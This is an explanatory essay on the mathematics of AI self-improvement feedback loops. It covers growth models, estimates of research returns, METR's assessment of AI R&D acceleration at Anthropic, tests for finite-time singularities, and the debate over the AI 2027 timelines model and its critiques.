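Suppose the level starts at 1 and k is 1 a year. The level then first grows at 100% a year, continuously compounded, whatever r is. If r = 1, it keeps growing at that rate and reaches e^t after t years.

For r = 0.5, let s be the square root of the level. If s rises by a small amount d, the level, s², rises by about 2sd, so the level grows 2s times as fast as s does. The equation gives the level's speed as √level, which is s. The speed of s is therefore s/2s, or ½ a year. The square root rises in a straight line from 1, and

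level = (1 + t/2)²

For r = 1.5, let u be 1 divided by the square root of the level, so that the level is 1/u². If u falls by a small amount d, the level rises by about 2d/u³. The equation gives the level's speed as level^1.5, which is 1/u³, so u must fall by ½ a year. It starts at 1 and reaches zero after two years, and

level = 1/(1 − t/2)²

| Years | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
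| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.27 | 1.28 | 1.31 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 1.8 | 3.61 | 6.05 | 100 |
| 1.9 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

After three months the highest level is only 3% above the lowest. After 1.8 years it is 28 times as high.

The same method works for any r other than 1 and gives

level = (1 + (1 − r) × k × t)^(1/(1 − r))

If r is below 1, this is polynomial growth of degree 1/(1 − r). The simulated epidemic described earlier had r = 0.96, which is why its degree was 25. If r is above 1, the bracket shrinks to zero and the level goes to infinity after 1/((r − 1) × k) years, which is called a finite-time singularity. With k = 1, that takes two years for r = 1.5 and ten years for r = 1.1.

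Each doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. For r = 0.5, the first three doublings take 9.9, 14.1 and 19.9 months. For r = 1, each doubling takes 8.3 months. For r = 1.5, the first three take 7.0, 5.0 and 3.5 months, and the infinite series of doublings takes 24 months in total.

### Deriving r from Jones's growth model

To apply this to AI research, Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. With a constant in front, it says

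rate of progress = c × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency and L is the amount of research labour. The power λ accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, progress is only 1.41 times as fast, because some researchers do the same work or get in each other's way.

The power β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a team of fixed size raises efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, it adds the same absolute amount every year, so the percentage gain shrinks. For a fixed team, r is therefore 1 − β, and any positive β makes growth slower than exponential.

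Research on many industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, points to a clearly positive β. Cunningham and colleagues cite two studies with the same finding for software and AI algorithms, Erdil and colleagues (2024) and Eth and Davidson (2025). People have kept efficiency growing exponentially by putting more and more effort into it.

Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can do the work of twice as many AI researchers, so L is proportional to A. Replacing L with A in Jones's equation gives

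rate of progress = k × A^λ × A^(1 − β) = k × A^(1 + λ − β)

so r = 1 + λ − β. Each improvement adds researchers, which speeds up research, but also makes the next improvement harder to find. Growth is faster than exponential only if λ is greater than β.

| λ | β | r | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Quadratic |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Exponential |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Infinite at a finite date |

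In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. The first row of the table is a counterexample, because AI systems do all the research and their progress still slows in relative terms.

The assumption that L is proportional to A could be wrong in either direction. A better model may contribute more than two copies of a worse one, because it can solve problems that neither copy could. But research also needs experiments, which use computing power. If a 1% rise in efficiency raises effective research labour by m%, then r = 1 + mλ − β. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.7, r is 0.8 if m is 1, and 1.05 if m is 1.5.

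### Estimates of the returns to AI research

Historical data can reveal the ratio λ/β without revealing either number. Dividing Jones's equation by A gives the relative growth rate of efficiency, c × L^λ × A^(−β). If that rate has been constant, the rise in L^λ must have exactly offset the fall in A^(−β). This requires

λ × growth rate of effort = β × growth rate of efficiency

so λ/β is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, both continuously compounded. Cunningham and colleagues call this ratio the return to research. When m is 1, a ratio above 1 means that r is above 1.

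They collect data for both growth rates. The staff of leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. One study put researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of training a model. With staff weighted at one third and chips at two thirds, research effort grew roughly threefold a year. The next table divides the efficiency estimates in their paper by that figure. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

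| What the estimate covers | Yearly growth in efficiency | λ/β |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Pretraining of leading models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, estimate from 2024 | 3 times | 1.0 |
| All stages, estimate from 2025 | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| All stages, estimate from 2026 | 10 times | 2.1 |

The plausible values lie on both sides of 1, so both slow polynomial growth and a singularity remain possible. The data on inputs are also poor. Estimates of training compute since 2024 are uncertain, and a company's headcount includes many people who do no research. There are no public figures for the computing power that companies use to run AI systems as research assistants. If that computing power has grown faster than other inputs, total effort has grown faster than the threefold estimate and every ratio in the table is too high.

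A ratio above 1 would not determine how fast a runaway happens. The ratio is 1.5 both when λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4 and when λ = 0.3 and β = 0.2, but r is 1.2 in the first case and 1.1 in the second. With k = 1, the first case reaches infinity after five years and the second after ten.

### Why Cunningham and colleagues judge the loop too weak so far

The ratio λ/β is only one part of today's loop, because people still do much of the research. Cunningham and colleagues multiply three numbers: the return to research, the effect of AI capability on research productivity, and the effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability. If the product exceeds 1, progress would keep accelerating even if a company stopped adding staff and chips, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration.

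They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. On their calibration, the product reaches 1 if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual gain has been around 9% per point since companies launched coding agents, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them.

Research productivity would have to grow 15% per point, which at 14 points a year compounds to about sevenfold a year (1.15¹⁴). The core loop provides a gain of 9% per point, about 0.6 (9/15) of the strength it needs, which compounds to about 3.3-fold a year.

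Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation rough and say the gain per point has been rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The 9% comes from engineers' own reports, and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. Todd cites a METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much it helped. Correcting for this overestimation would put the loop further below the threshold.

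Other loops could make up the difference. Better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, which make better AI. Davidson and colleagues worked out in 2026 how to combine such loops. They record how strongly each input speeds up the growth of every other input in a matrix, then calculate its largest eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of the loops. Growth accelerates if the eigenvalue is above 1.

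In the version that Cunningham and colleagues use, this reduces to adding up the loops' contributions. If the core loop contributes 0.6 and the loops through revenue contribute 0.3, the total is 0.9 and progress can't sustain its own acceleration. If the revenue loops contribute 0.5 instead, the total is 1.1 and it can, although neither the core loop nor the revenue loops would be strong enough alone. Cunningham and colleagues leave the revenue loops out of their calibration, partly because they expect those loops to be slower. A company can use a better algorithm within weeks, but a new data centre takes much longer to build.

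The acceleration could also be narrow. AI systems might get very good at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check the result, without improving as fast at most paid work. Progress in algorithmic efficiency would then accelerate while the economy grew much as before.

### METR's study at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on whether AI progress is speeding up further progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), their work was equivalent to that of two and a half full-time staff, and they held about fifteen interviews. They also examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic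 gave it free use of the company's models for the assessment.

METR judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, according to conclusions quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi. METR "would not be surprised" if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. That range is the team's judgement, not a statistical interval. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that members of the team disagreed with one another.

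The main public evidence is the estimate mentioned earlier, that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offers two explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would distort the comparison.

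The result also depends on unreleased models. Anthropic's technical report on its Haiku 5.5 model had given a speed-up of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Mowshowitz concedes that, based on public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared and no other change in the rate of progress.

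METR says its estimate could also be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

A company's progress can speed up for reasons other than feedback. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new method like this can speed up progress whether or not AI helped to find it.

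METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. It estimates that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but says other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. METR also heard that AI mainly assists researchers and rarely makes important contributions on its own. The formula r = 1 + λ − β assumes that AI does all the research, so it does not yet describe Anthropic.

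The 80% figure helps to reconcile METR's doubling with Anthropic's lower estimates. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the rise, the pace without AI would have been 1.2. AI would then have made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2/1.2), which fits both of Anthropic's estimates. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Mowshowitz writes that the company estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its September report on Claude Opus 5.5.

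Anthropic's private version of the August report was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied a factor of 1.97.

The exact number matters because a large enough acceleration has consequences under Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's Cotra went further, writing that the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed.

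Other evidence on AI's contribution is weaker. The Indian Express reported that, in informal polls, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had said of Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave these answers very little weight because people had answered quickly and because a person who works faster does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey, citing the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions.

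Code is easier to count than productivity. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argues that this implies at least a doubling of each researcher's total output, if the code is as good and as concise as before. For example, if a researcher's output grew only as the cube root of the amount of code, eight times the code would still double it. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. AI systems may write longer code for the same result, so the number of lines may overstate the gain.

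### The redacted evidence

Anthropic used its right to remove any non-public information to redact most of METR's best evidence. METR could say only that Anthropic had done so and which findings depended on the missing material. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

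Mowshowitz notes that the redactions also cover METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR saw no sign that limits on algorithms, computing power or data would prevent further progress in the next twelve months. But its view of these limits changed several times during the study, and METR says it is not confident in its conclusion. METR also writes that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, so even access to the evidence doesn't settle the question.

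### What a doubling of speed implies

Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation of the findings puts fully recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without people, less than a year away. This timeline requires the speed to keep rising, and a single doubling doesn't show that it will.

Suppose an index had been rising by 10 points a year and then gained 20 points the next year. Its speed could have jumped to 20 points a year and stayed there, climbed steadily from 10 to 30, or jumped to 30 and fallen back to 10.

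| Months since the change | Speed falls back to 10 | Speed stays at 20 | Speed keeps climbing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12.5 points | 10 points | 7.5 points |
| 12 | 20 points | 20 points | 20 points |
| 24 | 30 points | 40 points | 60 points |

All three would lead to the headline that progress had doubled. If each point stands for multiplication by a fixed factor, as on the Epoch index, a speed that stays at 20 points a year means a steeper exponential, and only a speed that keeps climbing means super-exponential growth. After six months the difference is a few points, and a company releases only a handful of models in that time.

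A one-off boost to research is not enough to produce even a steeper exponential. In Jones's model with λ = β = 1, if research effort triples every year, so does efficiency. If a new AI tool then doubles every researcher's output once, progress immediately becomes twice as fast, but the easier ideas also run out sooner. After six months progress is 1.41 times as fast as before the tool arrived, after a year 1.2 times and after two years 1.06 times. Efficiency ends up twice as high as it would otherwise have been, a lead of about eight months.

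To keep progress at double speed in this example, total effort would have to grow ninefold a year instead of threefold. So if Anthropic's pace stays at twice the old rate, and nothing else has changed, the help its researchers get from AI must keep growing. METR's view that AI's contribution has increased over time is consistent with this, but doesn't show whether the increase is enough to hold the pace steady or to raise it.

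The speed of progress is also weak evidence of whether r is above 1, because it depends on k too. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a number, modelled on the reproduction number of a disease, that compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly research gets harder. The paper finds that more productive research can speed up progress without changing whether improvements amplify themselves. The next table shows a fast process with r = 0.9 and k = 2, and a slow one with r = 1.1 and k = 0.5.

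| Years | r = 0.9, k = 2 | r = 1.1, k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 18 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 1,024 |
| 15 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| 20 | 9,765,625 | infinite |

The process with r = 0.9 is ahead for fifteen years, although its relative growth rate falls from the start. The other process is self-amplifying throughout, but its relative growth rate rises only from 50% to 52.6% in the first year, a change too small to detect in noisy measurements.

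Any estimate of r from Anthropic's acceleration depends on how much its staff and chips grew. Suppose efficiency rose tenfold over a period in which the pace doubled. If staff and chips stayed fixed, the relative growth rate is k × A^(r − 1), so 10^(r − 1) = 2 and r = 1.3. If they grew threefold, the result also depends on λ. With λ at 0.5, their growth would have raised the pace by a factor of √3, or 1.73, leaving a factor of only 1.15 for the feedback, so r would be 1.06. With λ at 1, their growth alone would have tripled the pace. Since the pace only doubled, r would be 0.82, which is below the threshold.

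This problem remains despite METR's finding that training compute did not start growing faster, because compute that grows at its usual rate still adds to the pace of progress each year. Estimating r would require figures that companies rarely publish. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to release data on how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between people and computing power, and what share of technical advances AI systems produce.

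## Growth faster than exponential

If rate = k × (level)^r and r is above 1, the level reaches infinity at a definite date. Other kinds of growth, such as factorial growth, overtake every exponential but stay finite at every date. One way to tell these kinds of growth apart is to compare how fast their doubling times shrink.

### How quickly doubling times shrink

Suppose a quantity first doubles in 4 months. If every later doubling also takes 4 months, growth is exponential, and ten doublings (growth by a factor of 1,024) take 40 months. The doubling times could also shrink in one of these ways:

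- The nth doubling takes 4/log₂(n + 1) months, which gives 4, 2.5, 2 and 1.7. For large n this shrinks in proportion to 1/ln n, and growth is roughly factorial.
- The nth doubling takes 4/n months, which gives 4, 2, 1.3 and 1. The first n doublings take about 4 × (ln n + 0.58) months, so the number of doublings itself grows exponentially. This is called double-exponential growth.
- Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, which gives 4, 3.6, 3.2 and 2.9. Growth is hyperbolic, with r = 1.15.

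In the last case, the doubling times form a geometric series, and the first n of them add up to

4 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) = 40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

For n = 10, 0.9ⁿ is 0.349, so growth by a factor of 1,024 takes about 26 months, instead of 40 with a constant doubling time. As n rises, 0.9ⁿ falls towards zero and the total approaches 40 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time, so the curve goes to infinity at month 40. A curve of this kind always reaches infinity after ten times its first doubling time.

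| Doublings | Always 4 months | 4/log₂(n + 1) months | 4/n months | Each 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 6.5 | 6 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 40 | 18.2 | 11.7 | 26.1 |
| 20 | 80 | 28.2 | 14.4 | 35.1 |
| 100 | 400 | 84 | 20.7 | 39.999 |

The table gives the month in which each curve completes that many doublings. Only one curve goes to infinity, at month 40, and for the first twenty doublings it is the slowest of the three super-exponential curves. At month 39 it has doubled 35 times, while the 4/n curve has doubled about 9,600 times. The 4/n curve stays ahead until the last instant before month 40, when its level is a finite number with more than 3,700 digits.

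### Ord's test for a singularity

In all three accelerating cases the doubling times shrink towards zero. The curve goes to infinity at a definite date only if they shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a general version of this test for any process whose speed depends only on its level, A. If the speed is f(A), a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ gives

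time to reach infinity = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

The integral is the area under the curve 1/f(A). If the area is finite, the process has a finite-time singularity, and the area is the time until it occurs. The speed f(A) must also be positive at every level from the starting level up, or growth would stall.

For f(A) = A², starting from 1, the area under 1/f(A) is 1, so the level goes to infinity after one unit of time. For f(A) = A, the area up to a level A is ln A, which rises without limit, so exponential growth has no singularity.

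Ord's most instructive case lies between these two:

rate of progress = A × ln A

The relative growth rate here is ln A, which keeps rising, so growth is faster than exponential. More specifically, it is double-exponential. A quantity that starts at 2 reaches 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. It never reaches infinity, though, because the successive doubling times add up to more than any fixed number. Going from 2ⁿ to 2ⁿ⁺¹ takes ln((n + 1)/n), which is about 1/n. The sum of these terms grows without limit because 1/3 + 1/4 is more than 1/2, and so is the sum of the next four terms, of the next eight, and so on.

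If the speed is A × (ln A)², the nth doubling takes a time roughly proportional to 1/n². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... converges to about 1.64, so this process has a singularity. A speed of A × ln A × ln ln A gives no singularity, but raising the last factor to any power above 1 produces one.

A process could follow A × ln A if A were the number of AI researchers and each researcher's contribution rose with the logarithm of A because researchers learn a little from one another's work. Ord considers this possible but fragile, since duplicated effort or ideas getting harder to find could easily slow growth below the required rate.

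The integral covers every level up to infinity, so data from a limited range can't settle whether it is finite. A process might behave as if r were 1.2 for several years and then as if r were 0.9. Ord still counts a measured r above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, but not as proof.

### Where factorial growth belongs

Ord's table of growth rates goes straight from A to A × log A. Factorial growth falls between them, as the following derivation, which is not Ord's, shows. The relative growth rate of t! is about ln t. To express this in terms of the level A instead of time, take Stirling's formula, ln A ≈ t ln t − t, and take logarithms again:

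ln ln A ≈ ln t + ln(ln t − 1)

When t is very large, the second term is small compared with the first, so ln t is roughly ln ln A. Factorial growth therefore satisfies

rate of progress ≈ A × ln ln A

The approximation improves slowly. At t = 100, ln t is 4.6 and ln ln A is 5.9. At t = 1,000,000, they are 13.8 and 16.4. For large A, A × ln ln A is smaller than A × ln A, so factorial growth is slower than double-exponential growth. Double-exponential growth does not reach infinity in finite time, so factorial growth has no singularity either.

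| Rate of progress | Time for the nth doubling | Growth | Infinite at a definite date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Constant | Exponential | No |
| A × ln ln A | Shrinks as 1/ln n | Roughly factorial | No |
| A × ln A | Shrinks as 1/n | Double-exponential | No |
| A × (ln A)² | Shrinks as 1/n² | Faster than any hyperbola for most of its course | Yes |
| A^1.15 | 10% less each time | Hyperbolic | Yes |

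### Feedback in steps

These equations assume that every small gain speeds up progress immediately. In AI development, a gain has to go through a feedback loop first. One system helps design, train and test the next, which then helps with the one after that. The generation time is the time one full turn of this loop takes.

Suppose the generation time is always six months and each generation adds the square of the current level.

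| Month | Level | Growth over the next six months | Doubling time during those months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 times | 6 months |
| 6 | 2 | 3 times | 3.8 months |
| 12 | 6 | 7 times | 2.1 months |
| 18 | 42 | 43 times | 1.1 months |
| 24 | 1,806 | 1,807 times | 17 days |

At month 30 the level is about 3.3 million. If the feedback were continuous, with the level A growing at a rate of A² per six months, it would go to infinity at month 6. With separate generations of constant length, the level stays finite, because only a finite number of generations fit before any date and each adds a finite amount. The doubling time still shrinks towards zero, so a forecaster who saw only the doubling times might wrongly expect a singularity.

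Ord proves that feedback in steps produces a singularity if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many generations fit before some date.
2. The level rises without limit as generations pass.

A singularity requires both conditions. If the first generation takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total is 24 months, and adding one point per generation is enough for the level to reach infinity at month 24. If generation n instead takes 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), the total time has no limit. No finite gain per generation can then produce a singularity, even if each generation multiplies the level L by 2^L.

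Ray Solomonoff, a computer scientist, described a loop of the first kind in 1985. Computing speeds were doubling about every two years. If AI systems running on those computers took over the research, each doubling of speed would halve the time the next one took. The doublings would take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on, and end in a singularity after 4 years. The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that a singularity doesn't require speeds to double each time. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, the generations take 2, 1/2, 2/9 years and so on, which add up to about 3.3 years. If it is only n times as fast, the sum is infinite.

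Real generation times are unlikely to fall to zero. According to Ord, a successor to the most advanced chip-printing machines might take decades, a better way to train a model takes months, and a better scaffold (the program around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps) may take seconds. The loops that take seconds change only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly unless the model also gets better. He concludes that such loops usually lead to super-exponential growth without a singularity, and suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times.

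Ord notes that a smooth process in which today's speed depends on the level a fixed time ago can't produce a singularity either, so the result doesn't depend on progress arriving in sudden jumps. But the lack of a singularity is little guide to how dangerous an acceleration would be. In the six-month example, the level stays finite but rises from 1,806 to about 3.3 million between months 24 and 30. Even a steady tenfold speed-up, with no change in the kind of growth, would produce a decade's worth of progress each year.

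### Ord's four phases

Ord sketches how an intelligence explosion might go if generation times have a minimum:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially.
2. AI takes over more of the work and shortens the generation time. The growth rate rises, so growth is super-exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its minimum, and capability grows exponentially again, much faster than before.
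4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off, so the fast exponential turns out to be the early part of an S-curve.

The second phase can mislead a forecaster. Suppose capability starts at 1 and doubles with each generation, and the first five generations take 12, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. Capability reaches 32 after 34.5 months. If each generation kept taking half as long as the last, capability would go to infinity at month 36. But if no generation can take less than a month, capability is only 64 at month 36 and then doubles monthly. A forecast that assumed the halving would continue would fit the second phase perfectly but fail within weeks.

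This picture assumes that each generation multiplies capability by a constant factor, which Ord calls plausible but does not derive from data. If each generation added a fixed amount instead, the third phase would be a straight line. If the factor kept rising, as in the six-month example, growth would stay super-exponential even after the generation time stopped falling. If improvements became much harder to find, the factor would shrink, and the fast exponential might never appear. The ceiling could also come early, well below the greatest physically possible intelligence, for example because of a lack of training data or a limit of today's neural networks.

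### The case for shrinking doublings in AI 2027

The pattern in which each doubling takes 10% less time comes from the timelines model published with *AI 2027* in April 2025. The model estimated when AI companies would have a superhuman coder, an AI that codes as well as their best engineers but much faster and more cheaply. One version extrapolated METR's 80% time horizon, starting at 15 minutes with a first doubling time of 4.5 months. The forecasters, including Eli Lifland, gave a little under 50% probability to shrinking doubling times and almost as much to a constant doubling time.

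Lifland estimated the horizon of a superhuman coder at ten years of work, and his colleague Nikola Jurkovic estimated it at a month and a half. The next table shows how long it would take to reach each horizon, counting a year as 2,000 working hours and excluding any speed-up of research by AI.

| Horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
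| 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

The disagreement about the required horizon moves the forecast date by 28 months if the doubling time is constant, but by only 8 months if the doubling time shrinks, because the curve then goes to infinity at month 45.

The main argument for shrinking doubling times starts from an imaginary AI system that reliably completes tasks that take a person ten years. Four more doublings would extend its horizon to 160 years. Kokotajlo finds it hard to believe that such a system would still fail at 160-year tasks, or that AI companies would need two more years to get it to succeed at them. He argues that at some point a system can handle tasks of any length as well as a person can, so the horizon must eventually become infinite. METR's original paper makes a similar point.

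A second argument concerns skills. Very short tasks require many separate pieces of specialised knowledge, while long ones depend more on general skills, such as planning, breaking a job into parts and noticing mistakes. According to Kokotajlo, going from one-day to ten-day tasks requires fewer new skills than going from six-minute to one-hour tasks. If AI systems gain skills at a constant rate, each doubling of the length of task they can complete should take less time than the last.

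The first argument depends on how one defines the horizon of a very long task. METR times only successful human attempts. Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but most mathematicians given seven years would have failed. A system that completed half of all such "seven-year" tasks might already outperform people, although its horizon was finite. The argument also leaves open when the acceleration begins. The horizon could grow exponentially until it reached several years and only then grow faster than exponentially, in which case the forecast for the next few years would be the ordinary exponential.

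Ord's theorem assumes that each generation adds a finite amount, so it doesn't cover the case where a new system stops failing at long tasks and its time horizon becomes infinite in a single step.

### titotal's objections

The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal pointed out in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* that the time until the horizon becomes infinite is the first doubling time divided by the fraction by which each doubling time shrinks, here 4.5 months / 0.1 = 45 months. The starting horizon does not appear in this formula, so a system with a horizon of a nanosecond would reach infinity on the same day as one with a horizon of 15 minutes. A Reddit user had tried a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds in the full simulation, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026.

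titotal also rejected the reasons the forecasters had given for choosing this curve. One was that companies now release models sooner after training them. Suppose a company finished training one model seven months before its release and a later model one month before. If the releases were 24 months apart, the company finished training the two models 30 months apart. Progress therefore looks faster on a chart of release dates than it really was, which is a reason to expect slower growth. Lifland agreed to remove this argument.

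Another reason was that going from one-week to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one-hour to one-week tasks. The arithmetic is consistent, since each gap is roughly six doublings and 0.9⁶ is 0.53. But titotal doubted the premise, because short tasks have far more tutorials and worked examples for a model to learn from, and a year-long job usually needs someone with years of experience. The forecasters had also cited the faster growth of 2024 and 2025, which titotal considered weak evidence because it could equally be a one-time boost or the start of a steeper exponential.

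The curves also fitted the past badly once the model included the speed-up from AI-assisted research. Run backwards, the model implied that research in 2022 was about 0.6 times as fast as it would have been without any AI, which makes no sense.

To show how little the data constrained the choice of curve, titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three parameters, to METR's measurements. The two were almost indistinguishable on past data. The shrinking-doublings curve, with each doubling 8.4% shorter than the last, reached infinity by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months at that date.

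### The reply

Lifland and his colleagues paid titotal $500 for finding errors and published a long reply at the end of 2025. They traced the absurd research speed to a bug. In the model, AI made research 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast once a superhuman coder existed. Halfway between the two, the code used the geometric mean, √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.1. Lifland had meant to apply the geometric mean to the gains above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or about 1.9. With this correction, the multiplier never falls below 1 when the model is run backwards. The correction also brought the shrinking-doublings curve much closer to the past horizons, though the team called this good luck, since they had not checked the fit before publication.

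Fixing all the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found moved Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 in this version of the model. The probability that one would exist by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

On the nanosecond problem, the reply says that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the ease of a doubling depends on how capable the systems already are. If the curve with a first doubling time of 4 months starts ten doublings lower, its first doubling takes 4/0.9¹⁰, or 11.5 months. The curve takes about 75 months in total to climb back to the original level and 40 more to reach infinity. With this correction, the starting horizon does affect the forecast, but the model's users have to supply a doubling time for each horizon.

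The team stood by the curve and wrote that they should have given shrinking doublings more weight. But when Lifland estimated how hard successive doublings would be, before working out what his answers would imply, he found that the model's curve accelerated too early. His own experience with coding suggested that the effect would become substantial only at horizons of weeks to months. He kept the curve because he found no equally simple one that matched his estimates better. So the strongest support for the 10% figure is the judgement of people with relevant experience, and even that judgement favours a later acceleration.

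### The AI Futures Model

The successor, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), still uses METR's trend to estimate when AI will reach the first milestone, an automated coder that can replace a company's entire coding staff. The model then estimates when AI will match the best human researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments, and how fast AI systems will improve after that. In some simulations this last stage takes only months, and in others progress stalls until more computing power is available.

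The model separates three influences on the time-horizon trend. Slower growth in computing power and staff would bend it downwards, and AI help with research would bend it upwards. The third is whether each doubling of the horizon is inherently easier than the last. Each doubling needs d times as many tenfold increases in effective compute as the one before, where d is a parameter called the doubling difficulty growth factor. Doublings get easier if d is below 1, stay equally hard if it is 1, and get harder if it is above 1. Lifland's median is 0.92, close to the 0.9 of the old model, but users can choose any value.

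Even if d is 0.92, so that each doubling requires less growth in effective compute than the last, the doubling time can stay constant or lengthen if effective compute grows more and more slowly.

According to AI Futures Project, the new model puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, mainly because it assumes that AI speeds up research less before then. The later date therefore did not come from dropping the accelerating trend.

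The forecast remains very sensitive to d. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Kwa reports that this one parameter, out of 33, can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. A commenter on an online forum set d to 1, which makes the horizon grow exponentially with effective compute, and reported a date of 2042. Kokotajlo also set d to 1 but kept his own values for the other parameters, and got 2035. The date therefore also depends on other parameters, such as how long a horizon an automated coder needs, on which forecasters disagree widely.

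A rough calculation shows why the date moves so far. Suppose an automated coder is 15 doublings away and the first doubling needs a tenfold increase in effective compute. With d = 0.92, all 15 doublings need (1 − 0.92¹⁵)/0.08, or 8.9, tenfold increases, compared with 15 if d = 1. At two tenfold increases a year, they would take about four and a half years with d = 0.92 and seven and a half with d = 1. If growth in computing power slows around 2030, as the model allows, the extra six tenfold increases would take much longer than three years.

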